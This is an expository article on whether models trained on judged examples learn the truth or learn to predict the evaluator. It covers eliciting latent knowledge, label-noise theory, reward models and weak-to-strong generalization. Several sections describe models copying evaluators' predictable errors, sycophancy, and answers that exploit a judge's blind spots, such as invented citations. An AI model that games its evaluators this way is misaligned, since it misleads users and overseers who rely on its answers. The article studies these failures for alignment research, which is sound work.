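# Imitating the evaluator versus tracking the truth in machine learning

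## Two things a model can learn from judged examples

Many machine learning systems learn from judged examples. A person, or a program standing in for one, marks answers as right or wrong, or as better or worse, and training adjusts the model until its answers get high marks. The model may learn the subject itself, or it may learn to predict the judge's marks, and both lead to the same answers wherever the judge is right.

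A student whose examiner has a faulty answer key is in a similar position. Suppose an exam has a hundred questions and the key is wrong on six, because the examiner copied those answers from an outdated textbook. A student who knows the subject perfectly gets 94, while one who has memorised the textbook without thinking about the subject gets 100. An employer who goes by the marks will hire the second student.

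Let Y be the truth about some question, E the evaluator's verdict on it, and D the model's answer. This notation comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical treatment of how to get a model to report what it knows. The evaluator is whatever supplies the labels or scores, such as a person, another model, an answer key or a test program. In the simplest scheme, the model earns 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise, a formula that does not include Y.

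Developers would rather reward D = Y, but that requires knowing Y, and often nobody does. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that is given weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and must predict whether the sun was shining. The developers have the same reports and no record of sunshine, so they can check an answer about rainfall but can only compare an answer about sunshine with their own guess.

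A training score might serve either of two goals. A model best meets an imitative objective by giving the answer the evaluator would give or approve. It best meets a truth-tracking objective by giving the correct answer, whatever the evaluator believes. Every score comes from the evaluator, so whether it serves the second goal depends on the kinds of mistakes the evaluator makes.

### What each kind of training rewards

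A modern language model goes through several kinds of training, and E is a different thing in each.

The first and largest set of judged examples is human text. The model reads a passage and predicts the next word, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the word the author wrote. This scoring favors true statements only because people often write them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, includes an example from a model that has had only this first stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. It gives the right name because that is a likely continuation. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, uses the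 example of a question about breaking a mirror, which a model may answer with seven years of bad luck because that is the likely continuation. The essay's point is that the model has made no mistake by the standard of its training. Early language models repeated popular misconceptions more often as they grew, though *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that still larger models have reversed the trend.

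With labelled answers, people write example replies or attach labels to examples, and the model learns to reproduce them. Friedl and colleagues use the case of an engineer who marks snippets of code as correct or incorrect. Here Y is whether the code works and E is the engineer's mark. Judging the code and predicting the engineer's mark are the same task until a snippet contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. When the label is a whole written reply, the score also depends on wording, so an equally true answer in different words scores lower.

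Approval is a looser signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is needed because training samples far too many answers for people to rate each one, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. There are thus two layers of imitation, since the reward model learns to imitate the raters and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

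Training a model to score well with a learned judge can weaken abilities that nobody meant to give up. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages trained this way. On tasks that called for English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source. The judge evidently gave little weight to the requested language.

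The remaining kind of training does not use opinions. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes training that teaches "taste" against a learned judge from training that teaches "judgment" against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check on a final answer. A measured outcome works the same way as a program. When a forecasting model predicts the next day's rainfall, that day's rain gauge reading supplies E. The score rewards passing the check or matching the reading.

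That is often much closer to Y, but still not the same. A test suite can pass code that fails on an input nobody thought to test. An exact-match check can reject a right answer in an unexpected format. Instruments can also break. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather station whose wind gauge jams and then always shows "no wind"; a model scored against that gauge would do best to report calm during a gale. Computer-checked proof comes closest to the ideal, and the main remaining risk is that people wrote down a different statement from the one they meant. All such checks cover only tasks with a checkable answer, which is the reason the developers of the Indian-language model gave for training a judge.

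### Truthful and honest answers

The difference between "truthful" and "honest" matters here, though people often use the words interchangeably. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals, Evans describes a system as truthful to the degree that it avoids saying false things, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but not truthful. If it instead says the Earth is round because that answer scores better on science quizzes, it is truthful but not honest.

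In the notation above, an answer is truthful if D = Y. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if D is the value of Y that the model considers most probable, given what it has observed. They find that honest and truthful answers can differ because the model lacks information or because it misunderstands the world. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat a wrong call in good faith, because he lacks the information to do better. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but he overrules a correct call because he mistakenly believes that someone has bribed them. If a model has neither problem, then under some technical assumptions its honest answers are the same as its truthful ones, so any false answer from a sufficiently capable model with enough information is dishonest.

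A weaker model may sincerely make the same mistake as its evaluator, which makes copying harder to diagnose. Suppose a model repeats an engineer's mistaken verdict that a piece of code is sound. It may have absorbed the engineer's blind spot and believe the code is sound, in which case its answer is honest but false. Or it may have found the bug and learned that the engineer will miss it. D and the score are the same in both cases.

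To tell them apart, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the model believes. Ren and colleagues ask about the same fact first in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie, and then several times in neutral terms. They count a consistent neutral answer as the belief. The model is honest if its statement matches its belief, and accurate if its belief matches the facts. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy rose steeply with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). The models are old by now, but the result is still good evidence that a test of correctness is a poor test of honesty, at least when a model has a reason to say something false.

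It is harder to say whether a consistent answer amounts to a belief. Evans asks whether GPT-3, an early language model, "knows" that the correct answer is yes if it can predict that a scientist would say yes and a layperson no. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) takes the strict position that honesty has no operational meaning when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Definitions of honesty also differ. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as stating both what one believes and what is factually accurate. Narrower definitions are more useful here, because this one merges the two notions and leaves no way to describe the quiz-taking flat-Earther.

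### Predictable and random error

The examiner with the outdated textbook makes predictable errors, which a student can foresee. When an examiner occasionally ticks the wrong box out of tiredness, the error is random, and studying won't help anyone exploit it.

Whether a model can predict the engineer's errors depends on the information it receives. Suppose the engineer tends to pass any function that carries a confident comment. The comment is part of the code, so a model that receives the code can learn this habit. Suppose the engineer is also careless late in the afternoon. A model that receives the time of each label can learn that too, but for a model given only the code, these errors are noise.

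Friedl and colleagues build this relativity into their definition. Write x for everything the model observes when it answers. The evaluator makes what they call learnable mistakes if, for some question in training,

the y that maximises P(E = y | x) differs from the y that maximises P(Y = y | x).

When the best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from the best guess about what is true, copying the evaluator scores higher than being right. If the evaluator's errors are random, the two guesses need not differ, because the truth can still be the best guess about the verdict.

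### When the judge cannot be wrong

On some questions, unlike those discussed so far, the judge can't be wrong. If the question is which of two birthday poems Maria likes better, her verdict determines the correct answer, and a model that predicts it perfectly has nothing left to learn. A rough test is to ask whether the right answer would change if the judge changed their mind. It would for the poems, but it clearly wouldn't for whether a function crashes on an empty list, since the engineer's opinion has no effect on the crash.

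*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a system for questions of the first kind. It tries to predict how each evaluator will rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so E and Y are the same by design. Imitation is therefore the right goal, but it is still difficult. Accuracy for individual people ranged from 38.6% to 65.5% on helpfulness and from 37.5% to 56.5% on harmlessness, and the system did not reliably beat always guessing a person's most frequent rating. Whether imitation is the right goal depends on how the question is worded. "Would this rater call the answer harmful?" has no truth beyond the rater, but "Is the answer harmful?" may well have one if it depends on what happens when somebody mixes two cleaning products.

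The dispute is over questions about people's own values. On one view, a person's stated preference is final, as with the poems. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues instead that people have limited knowledge and reasoning ability and a variety of biases, so asking whether someone prefers A or B may give a less accurate answer than asking again in light of a relevant argument. This assumes there is something for the answer to be accurate about, perhaps what the person would endorse after reflection. If there is, a model that copies first answers copies errors, but otherwise a model that departs from those answers is overruling people about their own preferences. No training score can settle which view is right, because the disagreement is over what Y is.

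In practice, judgments of taste and judgments of fact are mixed together. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, and gives the example of a blunt and a warm reply to someone who is panicking about a presentation. In that case, the rater's preference is most of what there is to learn. But a rater who compares two replies about medication gives a single verdict on both the tone and the dose, and the reward model gets no separate record of which part was taste.

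### The intended and the instrumental policy

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center did the most to give this contrast its present form, in a series of posts in 2021. He considered an obvious plan for getting a model to report what it has learned about the world. The plan is to collect questions that humans can answer reliably, train the model on the answers, and hope that it keeps answering well on harder questions. The model might learn what he called the intended policy, which reports the model's own picture of the world in ordinary language. Or it might learn the instrumental policy, which gives good answers only because they get a good score.

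In one of his examples, a model processes several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home. Suppose it can predict that somebody will blackmail her tomorrow. The intended policy is to report this when asked, whereas the instrumental policy is to give whatever answer the people who write the training labels would have given. That answer omits the blackmail if the blackmailer has fooled them.

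The instrumental policy covers more than imitating people. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* quotes an earlier definition of Christiano's, which is to produce, for each input, the output with the lowest loss, meaning the best score under whatever rule the developers have chosen. A model can therefore follow the same policy under a different rule, though its outputs will change. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later gave the name "human simulator" to a model that answers as a human judge would. Friedl and colleagues generalised this to "evaluation simulator", since the judge may be a machine.

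Christiano hoped for labels that, even if imperfect, are never wrong in a way the model can identify. If a person counting the chairs in a room misses one hidden behind another object, the wrong label does little harm as long as the model hasn't detected the chair either. He also said that many optimists he had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to come to report their beliefs honestly, while many alignment researchers doubted that the overall plan could work at all.

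## Theory: when copying an evaluator's errors scores higher than being right

Christiano hoped for labels that are never wrong in a way the model can identify. For yes/no questions with a simple score, this requirement is stricter than necessary, because a model that suspects an error still scores highest by telling the truth unless the error is more likely than not.

### The one-half condition

Suppose a model knows the right answer to a yes/no question and earns one point if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict. Let e(x) be the chance that the evaluator errs on inputs that look like x to the model. The true answer matches whenever the evaluator is right, so it earns 1 − e(x) points on average. The false answer earns e(x) on average, which is 2e(x) − 1 more than the true one, so it scores higher only when e(x) is above one half.

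Adding this up over all the inputs where it is positive gives the average gain per question from copying:

G = Σ p(x) · (2e(x) − 1), over inputs x with e(x) > ½,

where p(x) is the share of questions that look like x. The evaluator's overall error rate does not appear in the formula. Two evaluators can make the same number of mistakes and offer a copier very different rewards, depending on whether the mistakes cluster where the model can see them coming.

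Take 1,000 questions and compare a model that always tells the truth with one that always gives the likelier verdict.

| Evaluator's errors | Average number of errors | Truth-teller's score | Copier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain on 100 questions, none elsewhere | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10% chance on every question, at random | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| 60% chance on 200 questions, none elsewhere | 120 | 880 | 920 |

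When the evaluator's errors are random, the two models give identical answers, because the evaluator's more likely verdict is the true one on every question. In the last row, the evaluator makes more mistakes than in the first, but copying gains only 40 points because each of the 200 questions adds just 0.2. Despite its higher score, the copier is right 80% of the time in that row, compared with 88% for the evaluator, because it answers all 200 questions wrongly while the evaluator gets some of them right.

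Statisticians have studied faulty labels for decades under the name "label noise", and their results agree with the table. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives the classic result for random errors. If the evaluator flips each label with probability q, a model whose true error rate is r will disagree with a share q + r(1 − 2q) of the labels. At q = 10%, a perfect model disagrees with 10% of the labels, a model that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14%, and one that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better model still scores better on average, but as q approaches one half, the differences shrink towards zero and take more examples to detect.

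*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) extends this to error rates that vary from input to input. If e(x) is below one half everywhere, the classifier that best fits the faulty labels also best fits the truth. The proof assumes that, for a given x, the evaluator is as likely to mislabel a true yes as a true no.

That assumption matters when the model is unsure. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a snippet of code is broken. The engineer who labels it misses 30% of broken snippets and never rejects a working one. The chance that the engineer labels the snippet "broken" is then 0.7 × 60% = 42%, so answering "works" has the higher expected score, even though the engineer's error rate is well under one half. The general test, from the definition by Friedl and colleagues, is whether the best guess about the verdict differs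 from the best guess about the truth.

The threshold of one half also applies only to questions with two answers. With more options, copying the evaluator's errors scores higher only where the evaluator is more likely to choose some particular wrong answer than the right one. If the errors are spread evenly over s wrong answers, the evaluator must err more than s/(s + 1) of the time, which is half the time for one wrong answer and 90% of the time for nine. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) likewise finds that, when errors depend on the category, the tipping point depends on this spread rather than on the total number of categories.

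*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often copying human labellers' errors would score higher than being right. The researchers used the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs in ten categories, in which 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the faulty ones, then compared their predictions. They conjecture that the best guess about the label differs from the best guess about the truth on at most 4% of the pictures, so copying would rarely help even with this many wrong labels. The estimate comes from simple classifiers, though, and a model that predicted the labellers' errors better might find more pictures where copying them scores higher.

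### Errors distort confidence sooner than answers

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. These models, including those trained to predict the next word, are usually scored by logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label it received. Under this score, even small error rates matter. If a model is certain that some code works, but the engineer wrongly rejects 10% of such code, the model minimises its average loss by reporting 90% instead of 100%.

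Menon and colleagues give the general formula. If the model's own probability for yes is b, and the evaluator errs on input x at the same rate e(x) whether the right answer is yes or no, the probability of a yes verdict is e(x) + (1 − 2e(x))b. For b = 99% and an error rate of 10%, this is 89.2%. Reporting the honest 99% gives an average logarithmic loss of 0.51 against the evaluator's verdicts, compared with 0.34 for reporting 89.2%, because logarithmic loss heavily penalizes confident predictions that the verdict contradicts.

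The difference matters to anyone who acts on the stated probabilities. Suppose a team wants to inspect every snippet with more than a 10% chance of a bug. By the same formula, the cut-off on the model's reported scale should be 18% for code on which the engineer errs 10% of the time, and 34% where the engineer errs 30% of the time. The team can't set the cut-off without knowing e(x) for each kind of code, unless the cut-off is 50%, which is the same on both scales.

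Logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, define these as rules under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. Another is the Brier score, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects 0.79 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%. The similar-looking rule 1 − |p − y| is not proper. Under it, the same forecaster expects 0.58 points for saying 70% and 0.70 for saying 100%, so exaggerating raises their expected score.

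A proper rule rewards a forecaster for reporting its true belief about whatever y stands for. If y comes from an evaluator, the rule rewards an honest forecast of E, and the model can leave its belief about Y unstated. Friedl and colleagues point to another limit of using scoring rules to get honest answers. The rules reward honesty while a score is at stake, but a trained model must answer users when there is no score.

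Liu and Chen show how to correct a proper scoring rule when the verdicts contain errors. If the error rate is q in both directions, the corrected score is (1 − q) times the ordinary score against the verdict, minus q times the score against the opposite verdict, all divided by 1 − 2q. With q = 10% and one point for a match, a match scores 1.125 and a mismatch scores −0.125. A true answer then averages exactly 1 point and a false one 0, as they would if scored against the truth.

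The repair works only if the developer knows the error rate and the rate is the same for every task. It fails if the errors are predictable. In the first row of the table, the average error rate is 10%, but all the errors fall on 100 recognisable questions. With the repair, the truth-teller scores 1,000, as intended, but the copier scores 1,125.

Liu and Chen also give a method for estimating unknown error rates from several people's reports on the same tasks and knowledge of which answer is more common overall. The method assumes that, given the truth, people err independently of one another. Examiners who all learned from the same outdated textbook would break that assumption, because their shared mistakes would look like agreement on the facts.

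### What a more capable model can gain

e(x) depends on the model as well as the evaluator, because x contains only what the model can tell apart. Suppose an engineer mislabels 100 snippets out of 1,000. A weak model sees no pattern in the errors, so for this model e(x) is 10% everywhere and copying gains nothing. A stronger model notices that 80 of the errors fall among 100 snippets with a confident comment. On those snippets e(x) is 80%, and copying gains 60 points. A model that can foresee every error gains 100. The engineer and the labels are the same in each case.

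Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes, any model that achieves the best possible score must copy them. More information can never reduce the available gain, because a model can ignore the finer distinctions that the information lets it draw.

The argument so far concerns the highest available score, which training may not reach. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, suggest that models fail to learn some of the evaluator's errors because networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and the truth may be simpler than the truth with exceptions. They expect models to learn other errors, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. If raters reward agreement, "agree with the user" is a very simple rule that improves the score on many examples. A model is thus most likely to copy an error that is both predictable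 and easy to learn. Capability alone doesn't determine how many errors a model copies. In experiments with weaker models as supervisors, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors.

### Why labels alone cannot reveal the errors

A developer cannot find the predictable errors by studying the labels alone. Suppose the engineer passes every snippet that has a confident comment. Those snippets might all work, or the comments might mislead the engineer into passing broken ones. The labels would be the same in both cases, so collecting more of them from the same engineer would not help.

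Im and Grigas (2023) prove this idea in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. They describe two possible worlds that differ on a single kind of input. To illustrate with simple numbers, suppose that in the first world two thirds of the snippets of this kind work, and the engineer wrongly rejects a quarter of the working ones. In the second, one third work, and the engineer wrongly passes a quarter of the broken ones. In both worlds, exactly half of these snippets are labeled "works". The best answer is "works" in the first world and "broken" in the second, but no method can tell from the labels which world it is in.

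Their theorem gives a lower bound on the damage. Let ρ be a limit on the sum of the two error rates, for true yeses and true noes. For any learning method and any number of labels, there is a case in which the method's expected error rate exceeds the best possible one by at least ρ/16. Zhu and colleagues obtain a similar bound from the share of inputs on which the labels carry too little signal about the truth, including all those where the best guess of the label differs from the best guess of the truth. For yes/no questions, the unavoidable worst-case loss is half that share, because even a method that knew which inputs were affected could do no better than guess at random on them. They also show that training on the labels as if they were correct comes close to the best worst-case result any method could guarantee.

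These are worst cases for a developer who has only faulty labels. With further information or assumptions, how well a developer can do depends on the type of error. Random errors require more data but no correction. Class-dependent errors have one fixed rate for true yeses and another for true noes, and developers can correct for them once they know both rates. Im and Grigas explain that many methods estimate these rates from "anchor points", which are inputs whose true label is certain. If an engineer passes 15% of snippets that are certain to crash, the class-dependent assumption implies that the engineer also passes 15% of snippets with subtle bugs. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) describes an easier case, in which errors are one-sided. If the engineer never rejects working code, every "broken" label is reliable, and the remaining task is to separate working code from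 broken code among the snippets labelled "works".

Real error rates rarely depend on class alone. People mislabel a blurred photograph more often than a sharp one, as Im and Grigas note, and an engineer who catches every obvious crash may miss most subtle bugs. Anchor points don't help in such cases, because the error rate on hard inputs can't be inferred from the rate on easy ones. The two worlds in the proof both contain anchor points. Methods for input-dependent errors therefore rely on something more, such as a confidence score with each label or an assumption about which parts of an image cause mistakes. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) assumes a ceiling on each error rate and, according to Im and Grigas, also uses some examples that human experts have corrected.

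Deliberate tampering can be even harder to overcome if the opponent can change the questions as well as the labels. Diochnos considers an opponent who gets random opportunities to change a label. If these opportunities arise less than half the time, learning remains possible with enough data. If the opponent can also replace the question, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε once the tampering rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). For example, guaranteeing less than 5% error requires a tampering rate below about 4.8%.

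### When the model chooses what the evaluator sees

So far the questions have been fixed, so an evaluator's blind spot affects the score only as often as a question happens to fall in it. In training for approval, the model writes the answers that the evaluator judges, so it can favour answers that fall in the blind spot.

Suppose a model writes 100 candidate answers to hard questions, of which 10 are right and 90 are wrong. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept 9 of each, so half of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only 1% of the candidates were right, 92% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The judge's false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 10% in both cases. Accepted answers are more often wrong on harder questions because the model produces more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

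Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a formula for this in *Mining or Synthesis?* for the case where every right answer passes. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the share of candidates that are right, ε is the judge's false positive rate and ρ is the share of candidates it accepts. They tested the prediction on mathematics problems, where an automatic checker can pass a solution that reaches the right result through broken logic. Human experts re-examined a sample of accepted solutions and judged 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models repeating the check found far fewer errors, at most 24.4% and 12.6%, so using a model instead of the human experts would have hidden much of the problem.

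In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied generating programs until one passes the tests. More attempts cannot lower the chance that a passing program is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling no matter how much computing power is used. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

This argument that training for approval breeds error is weaker than it looks, because it describes only one round of selection. Suppose developers retrain the model to produce right and wrong answers in the proportions the judge accepted. Half of the next 100 candidates are right, and the judge accepts 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones. After another round of retraining, 90% are right, and after one more, nearly 99% are. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine because the judge is nine times as likely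 to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the corresponding result for a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares each answer's score with the average for a batch of answers to the same prompt. Let J be the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

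dp/dt = −k · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where k is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the scores. As long as the model gives both right and wrong answers, everything apart from J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out and the judge's errors only slow the process. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python and added errors to its rewards artificially, its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

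The selection argument assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, so it can fail when the judge's errors are predictable. Suppose that 9 of the 90 wrong candidates cite an invented study, and that the judge accepts all of these and no other wrong answer. The false positive rate is still 10%, J is still 0.8, and the first batch of accepted answers still contains 9 right and 9 wrong, but all 9 wrong answers now cite an invented study. In the next round, the judge accepts 45 of the 50 right candidates and all 50 of the wrong ones, and the share of answers citing invented studies grows in every round after that. J has fallen from 0.8 to −0.1, although the judge hasn't changed, because the model has stopped making the mistakes that the judge catches.

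Rad and colleagues allow for this when they note that the judge's error rates may drift during training. If they do, the equation gives only the direction at each moment. Measuring J before training therefore gives only weak reassurance about a judge with a consistent blind spot. Human judges also have blind spots, and experiments have measured how training raises their approval.

Errors in real test suites fall between the two extremes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with programming tests that were naturally too lenient but still had J above zero. The share of wrong answers drifted down in one of the three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up with twice as much training. Wrong answers therefore did not multiply, but they also did not die out as the theory predicts for the long run. Close to half of the mistaken reward went to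 code with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could have identified in advance.

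## Theory: how a model trained to copy can become more accurate than its evaluator

When an evaluator makes only occasional random errors, the correct verdict is still the one it is more likely to give. A model that learns from the evaluator and always gives the more likely verdict can therefore be more accurate than the evaluator. Psychologists measured this effect in human experts long before anyone trained a language model.

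### Formulas that outperform the judges they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had each used test profiles to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more psychotic or more neurotic. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of these scores to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

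When he compared both with the diagnoses, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it copied in 86% of cases. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the profiles were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons on the rest. The gain was small, though. The best weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.46, so copying closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologists and that sum.

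Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on different occasions. The formula always gives identical profiles the same rating. It receives only the 11 scores, so it cannot copy errors caused by the clinician's mood.

An identity known as the lens model equation separates the parts:

judge's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

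formula's accuracy = G·Rₑ

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums, so it measures how sensibly the judge weighs the evidence. C covers any accuracy the judge has that a weighted sum misses. In Goldberg's data the averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The weighted sum that predicts the judge's ratings therefore has an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The judge's own accuracy is 77% of that, or 0.24, plus a little under 0.05 from the second term.

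G appears in both lines. A formula trained to copy a psychologist who puts too much weight on one score will do the same, so it keeps the psychologist's bias even though it removes the inconsistency.

Dawes found the same pattern in 1971 with graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students, while a formula fitted to those ratings correlated at 0.25. However, the committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students. By 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes had come to doubt that such formulas succeed by capturing a judge's wisdom. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, had built some formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each item raised or lowered the score, and others with equal weights.

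| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, or better. The judges mainly contributed by choosing what to look at and knowing, for example, that higher test scores are a good sign. The rest of the gain came from the formula's restricted form, since a weighted sum cannot express most kinds of error in a person's ratings.

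The form can also make the copy less accurate than the evaluator. Dawes knew of one published failure, a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly and their formulas 72%. Several of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, and after Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the formulas beat their officers.

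Later reviews pooled decades of such studies. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, covered 259 tasks and found an average correlation with the truth of 0.64 for the formulas and 0.55 for the judges. The 0.64 is inflated because they computed it from the same cases used to fit the formulas, and they acknowledge that only new cases give a real test. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges could learn from feedback. Formulas were ahead in 42 of the remaining 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The advantage was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a 95% interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10, so formulas may have no advantage over experts. The effect is common but modest, and it has less room to appear with experienced judges because they are less inconsistent.

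### Many experts in one model

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical formula fitted to one psychologist. A formula fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33, as averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. Averaging also partly cancels opposing biases, such as when one psychologist gives a score too much weight and another gives it too little, which a formula fitted to one psychologist cannot do.

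A model that learns from the output of many people can do this averaging without being explicitly designed to. In a 2024 study, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the next move in online chess games. When they used only games by players rated up to 1000, the model reached a rating of about 1500, an effect they called "transcendence".

It did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that makes a model favour its most likely output instead of sampling in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are split evenly among six blunders. A model that samples in proportion plays the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but a model that always picks the most likely move plays it every time, because each blunder has a probability of only 10%.

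The players' mistakes must differ for this to work. If the 60% all take the same poisoned pawn, the low-temperature model takes it every time and plays the position worse than the people it learned from. The chess study proved that low temperature can produce the improvement, and its experiments suggested that variety is also needed. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to too little diversity in the games.

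### The misfit result

A trained model that serves as supervisor does not get tired. If it always gives the same input the same label, a capable enough student could in principle learn all of its errors. Yet a student often becomes more accurate than a weaker supervisor, as a GPT-4-level model did when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, and random errors like a clinician's cannot explain it.

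One line of theory ties the improvement to the student's failure to fit its labels. Charikar and colleagues proved the first version in 2024 for squared error, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended it in 2025 to a wider family of error measures. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, summarise the common form:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

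Both errors are measured against the truth. The misfit is the average disagreement between the trained student and the supervisor, and ε is a residual term that must be small for the result to be useful.

The early proofs are geometric. Each possible model is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between the models' answers. The student can reach only the points in a certain region, which is assumed to contain the truth and to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Training moves the student to the point in this region closest to the supervisor. At that point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality with ε equal to zero. For example, if the supervisor's squared error is 25 and the misfit is 9, the student's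 squared error is at most 16.

Training reduces the misfit, but the misfit is also the guaranteed gain. A student that reproduces every label has no misfit and so doesn't improve on its supervisor. A large misfit is not evidence of quality in itself, because a student that answers at random also disagrees with its supervisor a great deal, and ε is then large too. The result is attractive in practice because a developer can measure the misfit without knowing any true answers, but checking that ε is small is much harder.

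The two assumptions are also demanding. The set of functions that a modern classifier can represent is usually not convex, and nobody can confirm that it contains the truth. Xu and colleagues need neither assumption, but their guarantee holds on average over many training runs, not for each student. They also derive an explicit formula for ε. Many different supervisors could, by chance, have led to the same student. ε grows with the distance between the student's answers and the average of those supervisors' answers, and it is zero when the two coincide. The ideal student thus resembles Goldberg's average of 29 psychologists, although it was trained on only one supervisor. For one kind of regression, Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the student drives ε to zero while the misfit stays above zero.

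### What keeps a student from copying everything

Something has to stop the student from fitting all the labels. Goldberg's formulas were weighted sums, which were too simple to follow every rating. A student larger than its supervisor is not limited in this way, so recent work has looked for other limits.

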